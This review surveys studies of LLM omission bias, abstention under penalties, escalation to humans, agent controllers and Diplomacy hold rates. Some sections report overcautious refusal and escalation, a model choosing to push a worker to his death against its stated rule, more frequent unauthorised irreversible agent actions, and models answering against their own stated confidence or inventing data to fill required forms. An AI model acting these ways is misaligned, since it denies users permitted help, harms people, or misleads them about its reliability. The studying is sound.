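A model that tossed a coin for every answer would say "no" both times in 25% of pairs and "yes" both times in another 25%. The omission rate alone therefore mixes bias with inconsistency, and the gap between the first two columns better shows which way a model leans. By that measure, ten of the thirteen models lean toward inaction, some heavily. Gemini 2.0 Flash leans toward action, and Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o do too, but less clearly.

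In each of the three families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower omission rate. The biggest drop was in Llama, from 49.1% to 11.0%. With only three pairs of models, differences in training could explain this as well as size could.

The rates are high partly because of how Lee and colleagues chose the dilemmas. The eight main models averaged 30% omission bias on the selected pairs, about 17% on a random sample of all 657 pairs, and about 12% on a sample of the rejected pairs. The five additional models averaged 16.6% on the selected pairs and 7.5% on the random sample. Even the random sample consists of dilemmas written to be ambiguous, so the rate in ordinary requests for advice could be lower still.

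The selection does not invalidate the comparison between models, since they all answered the same pairs and their answers did not determine which pairs were kept. But because of the selection, 55% is not an estimate of how often Gemma 3 12B gives passive advice.

These rates also don't measure excessive passivity, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer. If a model has a view about which outcome is better, saying "no" twice goes against that view in one version, but we can't tell from the test which one. If it finds the outcomes equally good, declining to intervene is a harmless way to break the tie. Some moral theories also hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who accepts such a theory might say "no" to both questions about the deer on principle. The only hint about whether the "no" answers reflect such a principle comes from the prompts that made models more or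 less consistent.

### Four prompts

Lee and colleagues tried four sets of instructions for how the models should reach their answers. In the first, the model thinks step by step. In the second, it gives a tentative answer, then the strongest case against it, then a final answer. In the third, it gives a tentative answer, imagines the same situation with the default reversed, and then returns to the original question. In the fourth, it states a general moral principle in one sentence and applies it to the case. None of the instructions mentions a downside of inaction or tells the model to act.

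| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reversed default | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Averaged over the eight main models, thinking step by step cut omission bias by 16 points, but half of that drop became action bias instead of consistent answers. In the inconsistent answers that remained, models said "no" twice about as often as "yes" twice. This balance did not hold for every model. Gemma 3 12B's omission bias fell from 55.0% to 9.6%, while its action bias rose from 0.9% to 23.4%. GPT-4o mini still leaned toward inaction, with 27.1% omission bias and 6.5% action bias.

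The principle prompt worked better for most models than the overall average indicates, because it raised Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias from 49.1% to 89.6%. Without that model, the prompt reduced average omission bias from about 27% to 11%, the same as thinking step by step.

Asking models to imagine the reversed default did the most harm, though it might be expected to help because it has them make the same comparison as the test. Omission bias rose in all eight models, and in Gemini 2.0 Flash it went from 6.3% to 68.3%. Asking models to argue against a tentative answer, a standard remedy for bias in people, raised it in six of the eight.

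Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the answer or the reasoning comes first. They suggest that a model that is unsure and has to answer at once tends to favour inaction, and then uses any later reasoning to justify that answer. The two harmful prompts ask for a tentative answer first, while the two helpful ones put the reasoning first. To test this explanation, the researchers examined what the models wrote when they thought step by step about the 517 pairs they had originally answered "no" twice. The answers became consistent in 270 cases, stayed at "no" twice in 174, and changed to "yes" twice in 73.

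Language about duties, principles or moral theories was more common when answers changed, but no more common when the new answers agreed with each other. It appeared in 60.7% of the cases that became consistent and 44.8% of those that stayed the same, which fits the explanation, but also in 61.6% of the cases that swung to "yes" twice.

The four prompts also differ in ways other than order. The harmful ones make the model consider a second position before it answers, which may make it less certain. A more direct test of the explanation would be a prompt that asks for a tentative answer, then ordinary step-by-step reasoning, then a final answer. If early commitment is the cause, that prompt should also raise omission bias.

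### Is the bias an artefact of wording?

Lee and colleagues conclude that omission bias is not merely a product of prompt wording and may reflect deeper tendencies in the models. The first claim is hard to establish with their design because "no" always means inaction, so a habit of answering "no" could look like omission bias. Their principle prompt forbids the model from using "yes", "no" or the question's action verbs while it states its principle. If a habit of answering "no" caused much of the bias, temporarily avoiding the word should reduce it, and the average bias did fall for seven of the eight models.

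*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that changing the answer format, from the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could alter models' moral judgements. It argued that earlier conclusions about those judgements do not stand.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examined the tendency to answer "no" in much more detail. Huang put twenty dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, one of them adapted, to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at 23 reasoning settings, for 1.35 million trials in total. He asked questions in pairs, typically whether the model approves of an action and whether it opposes it. He also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the instructions, and replaced the words with neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no. If the bias is toward the word "no" itself, it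 should disappear when the word is replaced, but if it reflects a reluctance to endorse anything, it should remain.

The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position, and they were strongest when models answered without reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a reasoning budget, its bias toward particular answer words fell from 0.38 to about zero on Huang's scale, where zero means no such bias. However, models did not always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls.

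Some newer models seemed to lean the other way. With neutral labels, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning favored whichever letter stood for "yes", by 0.42. The ordinary test didn't show this because the word and position effects offset it. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the estimates fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. So there is little reason to assume that current models share a general leaning toward "no", or that newer ones have reversed it.

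The wording matters most when a model is undecided. When a model clearly favoured one side of a dilemma, both versions of the question gave the same verdict. When it was close to a tie, the two versions gave different verdicts, and the difference was in a consistent direction. Lee and colleagues found that omission bias rises as the five moral roles disagree more, which they take as a sign that their test measures something real. The effect of wording offers another explanation. Dilemmas that divide the roles are probably close calls for the tested models too, and on those a small bias towards the word "no" would be enough to produce "no" to both versions.

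Two other details suggest the same thing. GPT-4o, the model without a "no" bias in Cheung and colleagues' draft, has the lowest omission rate of the thirteen in the table. And the models in the main test had to answer directly, without reasoning first, which is when the answer word can affect the choice most.

These results don't show that omission bias is only a tendency to answer "no". Cheung and colleagues varied the wording of the question separately from which option was inactive, and found both a bias towards "no" and a bias towards inaction. Huang's experiment concerns the wording, and he does not report how the models' judgements change when inaction leads to the opposite outcome. The most reasonable reading is that the older chat models did prefer inaction, but that the causes of the newer models' omission rates in the table are too uncertain for those rates to measure how much of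 that preference remains.

A better method is to ask models to state in their own words what they would do, as Huang also did, with two other models classifying the answers. The models committed to a course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored. The classified answers closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (median correlation 0.87). Asking a model about both versions of the deer case this way would remove the "no" problem.

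For most of the models, Lee and colleagues' prompting results point to a shallow default rather than the deeper tendencies they suspect. Asking a model to think step by step gives it no new facts and no order to act, yet just over half of the pairs that had been answered "no" twice became consistent. If the models had been following a principle of non-interference, reasoning should have left most of those answers unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B may be an exception, since step-by-step reasoning left its omission bias at 38.1% and the principle prompt made the bias much worse, though a small model may just have handled the longer prompt poorly.

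### Which actions models avoid

A general preference for inaction should apply to all kinds of action. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, saving the five means pushing a bystander in front of the trolley. In both versions, saving five people requires an act that kills one.

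Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, including these two. The models chose between labelled actions listed in random order, so the word "no" could not affect the result. All ten chose to pull the lever in more than 90% of runs. On the footbridge, nine of the ten chose inaction in more than half of runs, even when the prompt gave them a ranked list of moral rules that put reducing harm to humans first.

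Declining to push is excessive passivity by the standard that list states. But the models seem to avoid causing harm directly, and the lever result shows that they were not avoiding action in general. They followed the rules less as the harm became more direct, and least when obeying meant throwing someone from a lifeboat or killing a patient for his organs. Developers probably want models to hesitate in such cases, and Singh and colleagues caution that their test is not an argument for letting users override safety behaviour. They also score refusals as leaving the default in place, so some of the inaction is plain refusal. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused 19% of prompts.

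Depending on the model, between 14.0% and 27.4% of choices across all the dilemmas were wrong by the stated rules both with and without the instruction. Singh and colleagues argue that only training, not prompting, can fix these cases. This goes further than their evidence, since they tried only one style of instruction and acknowledge that its phrasing may explain some of the failures. Some of the wrong choices were also actions rather than failures to act. In one case, Command-R 7B chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, although its first rule was to minimise harm to humans. It explained that the robots could help in future rescues.

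A comparison of two OpenAI models also suggests that reluctance to cause direct harm can weaken. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini for advice on both trolley cases, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o never advised pushing, while o1-mini advised it 40.1% of the time and refused to answer 33.1% of the time. The study used one wording for each case and did not reverse the default, so the difference could reflect a weaker omission bias or a stronger preference for saving more lives. The models also differ in ways other than reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the result.

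### Advice is not action

Most of these experiments forced the model to choose, which people asking for advice seldom do. In the trolley case, GPT-4o avoided a clear answer in 26.1% of responses by discussing how hard such choices are. Lee and colleagues' instructions forbid this, and Huang's free-text prompt tells the model that it must decide. Forcing an answer can make a model look more decisive than it would be in conversation, or turn a sensible "it depends" into a "no" that counts as passivity. It also prevents the model from asking a question, as people mostly did when a mistake would be serious.

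Refusals add to the uncertainty, because small changes in settings can remove them. Without extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly every request to rate Huang's two dilemmas about a vet. With a thinking budget it refused none, although it seldom used much of the budget. A study that counted refusals as inaction would have found the model extremely passive on these dilemmas without extended thinking, but not with it.

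A recommendation to leave the deer alone also doesn't show what a model would do if it controlled the outcome itself, because the person it advises takes the last step and may ignore the advice. Maier told PsyPost that it is still an open question how the models' biased advice affects people's own judgements.

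## Answering, abstaining or handing over when errors have a stated price

The moral dilemmas had no agreed answers, so researchers couldn't judge whether a "no" was too passive. Tests that state a penalty for mistakes avoid this problem, because the penalty determines the best policy and researchers can compare a model's behavior with it. In most of these tests, models usually err by answering too readily, which is evidence against the idea that they are passive in general. Some models do abstain or hand over too often, but this depends heavily on how the prompt offers the option. Changing the stated penalty often changes models' behavior much less than it should.

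### When abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability *c* of being right can expect *c* − (1−*c*)λ points from answering. That is more than zero when

*c* > λ/(1+λ)

This is the general decision rule with a gain of 1, a loss of λ and no loss from delay. When λ is 4, the threshold is 0.8. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 if it answers, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

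| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score from answering when 60% sure | Expected score from answering when 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 91% | −3.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 99% | −39.4 | −9.1 |

Some tests state the threshold and derive the points from it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a threshold of 0.85 means that a right answer gains 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. The loss is about 5.7 times the gain, so the best policy is the same as for the penalty of 5.7 described above.

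The first row of the table describes most ordinary tests of models, where guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluating models this way teaches them to guess.

### Large penalties, few abstentions

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the scoring above in a test called RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, questions from Humanity's Last Exam (which is very hard even for experts), a graduate-level science set and a school maths set. The prompt stated the penalty, which ranged up to 100, and the model either answered with a confidence level or abstained.

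As the penalty for errors rose, the models kept answering almost everything, when they should have answered less often. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, but that was correct, because a penalty does not change how likely an answer is to be right.

On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models scored below zero when the penalty was 10 or more, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores zero. Wang and colleagues also calculated how each model would have scored if it had abstained whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows four models, with scores divided by 1+λ so that large penalties don't dominate the average.

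| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from its own decisions | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was often low, but it answered anyway. On the science questions, 99.5% of its decisions at these penalties went against its stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the further problem of being so overconfident that following its stated confidence would still have lost a lot of points.

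Stated confidence can also be too low. GPT-5-nano got nearly all the school maths problems right but reported about 81% confidence on average. If it had acted on its stated confidence, it would have abstained too often and scored slightly lower.

A second version of the prompt instructed models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, but this made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have a deep prior in favour of answering, which simple prompting can't easily override. One added instruction is limited evidence for that conclusion, particularly since both versions of the prompt also included the instruction "Provide your best answer".

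### Splitting the decision into steps

Tests with high penalties can only show whether models answer too often. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether they refuse too often, by varying the stakes in both directions. Six GPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2024 answered four-option questions on medicine, general knowledge and graduate-level science, and could refuse for 0 points. In the high-risk settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4 or 8, so a model needed to be at least 80% or 89% sure to justify answering. In the low-risk settings, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. A model should never refuse in these settings, because even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, which is enough to gain points on average.

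On the science questions, models sometimes answered when they should have refused and sometimes refused when they should have answered, but answering too readily did far more damage. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always best, yet models refused only 6 to 42% of the questions. When a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, models still refused some questions, which was clearly too passive because answering could not lower their score.

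The models do this even though they can do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a plain gamble among four options, refusals in the setting with nothing to gain rose to between 93 and 99%. The researchers think models struggle to combine three skills that they have separately: answering the question, estimating their confidence and working out the expected score. To fix this, they tried listing the three steps in a single prompt, and also splitting them across three prompts, each of which passed its result to the next. The table gives average scores on the science questions, where answering everything correctly scores 1 and refusing everything scores 0.

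| Prompt | High risk (gain 1, lose 8) | Low risk (gain 8, lose 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Scoring stated | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Three separate prompts | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Telling the models how answers would be scored barely helped. Separate prompts helped a great deal at high risk, although the average score was still worse than refusing every question. At low risk, they made the models refuse too often, and Wu and colleagues suggest not offering a refusal option when guessing is expected to raise the score. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, also needed separate prompts. With a penalty of 8, DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.41 when the prompt stated the scoring and −0.23 with separate prompts.

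GPT-4o's results suggest that splitting the task into separate prompts does not fix overconfidence. With separate prompts, it scored −0.05 on the science questions when a mistake lost 8 points, but −1.12 when a mistake lost only 4. Its other scores imply that it got about 52% of the questions right, so unless it could tell which ones it knew, it should have refused nearly all of them in both settings. The most likely explanation is that it usually put its confidence between 80% and 89%, which was high enough to answer when a mistake lost 4 points but too low when it lost 8. If so, it followed the rule but overestimated its chance of being right.

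### Wording moves models more than the price does

Adding one line to a prompt can make models abstain when large penalties do not. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%.

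With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although it should have risen. In the formula for waiting, these models have a large *c*, the effect of wording, and a *b* close to zero, so they hardly respond to the stakes.

The same models could therefore be too bold or too passive depending on one line. Without it, all 12 scored worse at a threshold of 75% than they would have by always abstaining, but with it they answered only 7% of the questions at a threshold of 50%. Moon compared this second result with a rule applied outside the model, which rescaled the model's rating of its own answer to match its actual accuracy and gave the answer if the result was above 50%. The rule answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. Its gain in points over always abstaining was more than three times that of the models with the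 added line, which were thus far too passive at this threshold. The comparison somewhat favors the rule because Moon set the scale using the same questions, and the rule's advantage disappeared in one of two tests that applied the scale to a different set.

Moon also stated the chance of being right in the prompt, so that the model only had to compare two numbers. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this exercise, but still barely responded to the threshold when deciding about their own answers.

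*I-CALM* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5 mini. At first, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, so the model should have answered only when it was more than 70% sure. 42% of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 meant it should have been more than 99% sure, but 43% of its answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had more effect, reducing the share of wrong answers to 29%. Even then, the model should have abstained every time, since a right answer earned only 1 point. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns a reward affects models more than the size of the reward.

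These results fit better with a shallow default toward answering than with the deep one Wang and colleagues suspect. But the effect of offering abstention varies. Wu and colleagues' prompt also listed refusal as an option, and their models still refused far too seldom at high risk. Moon's main models are also small, but in a trial by Kalai and colleagues that Moon describes, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

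Models' decisions to abstain partly reflect their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured how confident four models were on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention much better than features of the questions did. When the researchers strengthened an internal confidence signal in one model, Gemma 3 27B, it abstained less. Their prompt strongly encouraged caution. It included "It's better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them did. Even so, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

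They also told models to abstain below a stated confidence. According to Moon, abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%. Choosing at random among four options would be right 25% of the time, so nearly all of those abstentions were mistakes.

### Orders to answer, and forms that require it

Many deployed assistants have an instruction to always answer. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested such instructions on 11 models, with 67,221 scored responses across the whole study. The tasks included questions with no valid answer, requests that needed clarification and draft solutions with errors. For the unanswerable questions, the added instruction was to choose a letter and not to refuse or claim a lack of information.

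Much of the study combines this instruction with a threat to shut the model down or replace it, but one condition uses a harmless message instead, which isolates the instruction's effect. In that condition, accuracy fell significantly in eight of the 11 models. It dropped from 84% to 58% in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 78% to 62% in GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6's drop from 85% to 82% could be due to chance.

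In the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly declined every unanswerable question at baseline, but only 15.7% of them when the prompt included both the threat and the instruction. With both, its overall accuracy fell about three times as much as with the instruction alone. Accuracy fell more than twice as much in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, but in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 it fell less than with the instruction alone.

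Obedience is a simpler explanation for these results than Kumar's, which is that models' ability to think about what they know collapses. The instruction forbids the response that the test counts as correct, and for the draft solutions it falsely states that the solution is right. A model that complies loses points even if it could have identified the correct response. The finding matters in practice because a developer may add such a line without realising that it removes the option to abstain, but it is weak evidence of how models behave when they are free to choose.

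A form can have the same effect without any order. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and asked how people were reacting. In ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for the mood of the replies, it made one up in all 40 trials. When the form also accepted "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 never made one up.

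Letting models say on the form that the evidence is insufficient helps only some of them. Nine open models still invented reactions in 60 to 100% of trials when they had that option. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, refused to fill in the form with required fields in all 40 trials. It wrote an explanation in prose instead, which software expecting a completed form would treat as a failure. The software around a model can turn a justified abstention into an answer here, much as it can turn an error into a hold in Diplomacy.

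### Handing a decision to a person

Models look more cautious when the alternative to acting is handing the decision to someone else. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose to act on its prediction or escalate the decision to a human. The prompt included a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The researchers varied this accuracy and estimated the level at which each model escalated half the time.

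If a mistake is *R* times as bad as escalating, a model should act when its chance of being right is above 1 − 1/*R*. With *R* = 4, the threshold is 75%. In the general decision rule, this means no gain from success, a loss of 4 from failure and a loss of 1 from escalating. The last column of the table uses the same formula to find the *R* at which each model's threshold would be right.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Price of a mistake that would justify this, relative to escalating |
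|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

For the last two models, the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even when the hint is always right, so no price would justify their threshold. The other models' defaults would suit some jobs and not others. If a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, six of the eight models would escalate too often. This is the strongest evidence of passivity in these tests. But the prompt had not yet stated a price, so for all but the last two models, it shows what they do by default and not that they were wrong.

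Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than its smaller version. Confidence did not predict the threshold either. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy more than any other model but still escalated most of the time.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong decision cost four times as much as escalating, and counted how often the models made the better choice given those costs.

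| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No price stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Price stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no price stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning and price stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the price made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B without extended reasoning, but produced a 17-point gain with it. GPT-5-mini improved even at its lowest reasoning setting, which doesn't switch reasoning off completely. The researchers conclude that stating the price helps mainly reasoning models, though this rests on only two models. Those two also had the lowest thresholds, so the experiment shows that a stated price can make a bold model more cautious. It doesn't show whether a stated price would get an overcautious model such as Llama 3.3 70B to act, which is the more important question for passivity.

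### Training models to follow the price

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the price of a mistake and compared the result with the price of escalating, which they set at 1. At 80% accuracy and a price of 4, for example, the expected loss from acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so the model should act. After training, the model made the better choice in 98 to 100% of cases, including 100% on film recommendations, which the training had left out. The test used the same prices as training, from 2 to 50.

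The model had learned a calculation but still needed the hint for the probability. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically 75 to 85%, and calculated correctly from that figure. On the two subjects tested this way, the share of better choices fell to about 84%, and at a price of 4 it was between 48% and 68%.

Moon tried the harder task of training a model, OLMo 3 7B, to apply a threshold to its own knowledge. After training on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected this. In both cases, however, the trained behaviour was evidently easy to override, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made the model answer more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%, where it had otherwise answered at most 5%.

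### When an agent can ask, look things up or act

An agent that uses software tools can do more than act or hand over. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small separate model, a controller, to decide whether the agent should ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. To find the best choice, they saved a simulated task at 1,036 points and tried every permitted option from each, which produced 3,115 outcomes. Their score counts success and subtracts penalties for the interaction and for irreversible actions without authorisation.

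Always asking lowered the average score by 0.16 compared with the best single option, and always taking the irreversible action lowered it by 0.21. Always searching lowered it by less than 0.01. Prompting a model to consider costs when choosing did not beat a plain prompt.

The trained controller raised agents' scores on unfamiliar tasks by 0.02 to 0.06 on the benchmark's own scale, but for two of the three agents the margin of error included zero. Unauthorised irreversible actions also became more common in every evaluation that reported them. The controller helped only when it handed control back to the agent after making the same choice three times in a row. With this rule, it overruled the agent at 23% of decision points and the score rose by 0.03. Without it, the controller overruled the agent at 93% of decision points and the score fell by 0.07. Liu and colleagues could not establish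 that the controller's choices were better than a fixed schedule that intervened about as often.

The best choice was hard to identify even with every cost fixed. When Liu and colleagues repeated the trials three times, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 decision points, so a single run is weak evidence of whether an agent should have asked first or gone ahead.

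## Diplomacy: prompts that tell models to stop holding

When there is a stated penalty for a wrong answer, models mostly answer too readily. In Diplomacy, many models do the opposite and leave most of their armies where they are. The game has no explicit penalty for waiting, but it has a winner, so researchers can check whether a model that waits less does better.

### When a hold is a mistake

The seven powers compete for 34 marked provinces called supply centres. Russia starts with four and the others with three. The first power to own 18 centres wins. A power that captures centres can build more armies and fleets. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and the game involves no chance.

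Under the rules in Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. Each unit has a strength of 1, and each supporting unit adds 1. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence.

A power with three centres needs 15 more to win, and holding captures none of them. Holding is often the weaker choice even for defence, because a unit that supports a neighbour also stays in place and usually defends its own province just as well.

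Sometimes holding is right. Under the rules described in *No Press Diplomacy*, by Paquette, Lu and colleagues, centres change owner only once a year, after the autumn moves, so a unit that enters an enemy centre in spring must still be there after autumn to capture it. A unit also can't receive defensive support while it is trying to move. Suppose an army faces an attack with a strength of 2. If the army holds with one neighbour's support, its strength is also 2 and the attack fails. If it tries to leave and another unit blocks its way, it defends alone with a strength of 1 and loses the province.

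So a high hold rate is a reason to suspect that a model is too passive, but it doesn't prove it. The hold rate of good human players would be a useful standard, but Duffy and colleagues don't report it.

### What the models are told

Duffy and colleagues built software, called a harness, that runs the game, describes it to the models and turns their replies into orders. For each unit, the description lists the nearest enemy units, the nearest centres to capture and the legal orders. It also includes the model's private diary, its rating of each rival from enemy to ally, and a record of past orders. The models exchange messages before each round of moves.

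In the main comparison, the tested model played France in 20 games, each ending no later than the game year 1925. Its six opponents were copies of Devstral-Small, an open 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. Duffy and colleagues report that many models, especially the smaller ones, used more than half of their orders to hold. Stronger models held less, and few models other than the largest made much use of supports and convoys.

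The score in this comparison barely penalises passivity. It is the number of years survived plus the number of centres owned, with a bonus for winning early. If the years count from 1900, as the published scores imply, France gets 28 points for surviving to 1925 with only its three original centres. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model from the same company, averaged 31.1, and OpenAI's o3, the best model, averaged 41.2. So wins are a better test of whether holding does harm.

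### Three prompts

Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful prompts to reduce holding. In Version 1, they told the model to "Support YOUR OWN attacks first", then allies' moves. In Version 2, they told it that "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" and that even failed moves force enemies to defend.

Version 3 switched to absolute slogans, including "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and "MOVES = VICTORY". It described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards" and required the model to state a number of centres, above zero, that it would capture. It also included more examples of support orders.

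The table shows Mistral-Small's response. The last column gives the change from the previous row in log-odds, the scale used earlier to compare changes that start from different rates.

| Prompt | Main addition | Share of orders that were holds | Change in log-odds of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 58.9% | – |
| Version 1 | ranking of orders | 45.8% | −0.53 |
| Version 2 | cost of holding, value of failed attacks | 40.8% | −0.20 |
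| Version 3 | slogans, capture target, more examples | 24.1% | −0.77 |

Under version 3, moves made up 66.1% of orders, which leaves about 10% for supports and convoys. In total, holding fell by about 1.5 in log-odds, which is a large effect. Duffy's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, published by Every, reports that all the models reacted similarly. The paper's AAAI 2026 version has the same hold, move and win figures as the preprint.

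The prompt that explained the drawbacks of holding, version 2, made the smallest difference. This is weak evidence that Mistral-Small responds to commands and slogans more than to reasons, because version 2 came after version 1 had already removed some of the holds. Version 2 may also have told the model little that was new, since the baseline prompts printed in the preprint already include "Avoid passive hold moves" and "Holds tend to be wasted orders".

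It is unclear whether Duffy and colleagues measured the 58.9% with exactly those baseline prompts. If they did, Mistral-Small used most of its orders to hold despite an instruction not to. That result alone would have suggested that its passivity was deep-seated.

The two versions also differ in accuracy. Version 2's point about failed attacks is correct, because an attack on a supporting unit cancels its support even if the attack fails. But Version 3's "0% win rate" is false, since players who sometimes hold do win. This false claim makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that believed it would be responding to the stated stakes rather than the slogan's tone. Mistral-Small evidently did not take the claim literally, since about a quarter of its orders were still holds.

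Version 3 combined a false statistic, a role, a target and examples, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. A better experiment would add each part to the baseline separately and test reversed slogans, such as "castle guards, not conquistadors". It would also separately count holds in positions where holding is right, such as when a unit is in a centre it entered in spring. A model that stops holding there too is following the prompt regardless of the position.

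### Did bolder play win more games?

The evidence on winning comes from Devstral-Small, which won 3 of 10 games as France with the baseline prompts and 9 of 10 with version 3. It also captured nearly twice as many centres with version 3. If the prompts made no difference, chance would divide the 12 wins at least this unevenly about 2% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The improvement in win rate is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 81 percentage points.

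This is good evidence that the baseline play was worse than it needed to be, but weaker evidence that holding was the reason, because version 3 also improved how well models carried out their plans. Move orders succeeded more often with each new version, and Mistral-Small's success rate for support orders rose by 18%.

In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues improved execution without calling for aggression. They replayed a single phase of the game many times with Devstral-Small in charge of all seven powers. A larger share of orders succeeded when the prompt included an explanation of support orders with 12 examples, or a short repeat of the list of legal moves. Some of the six extra wins may therefore have come from more competent orders rather than bolder ones.

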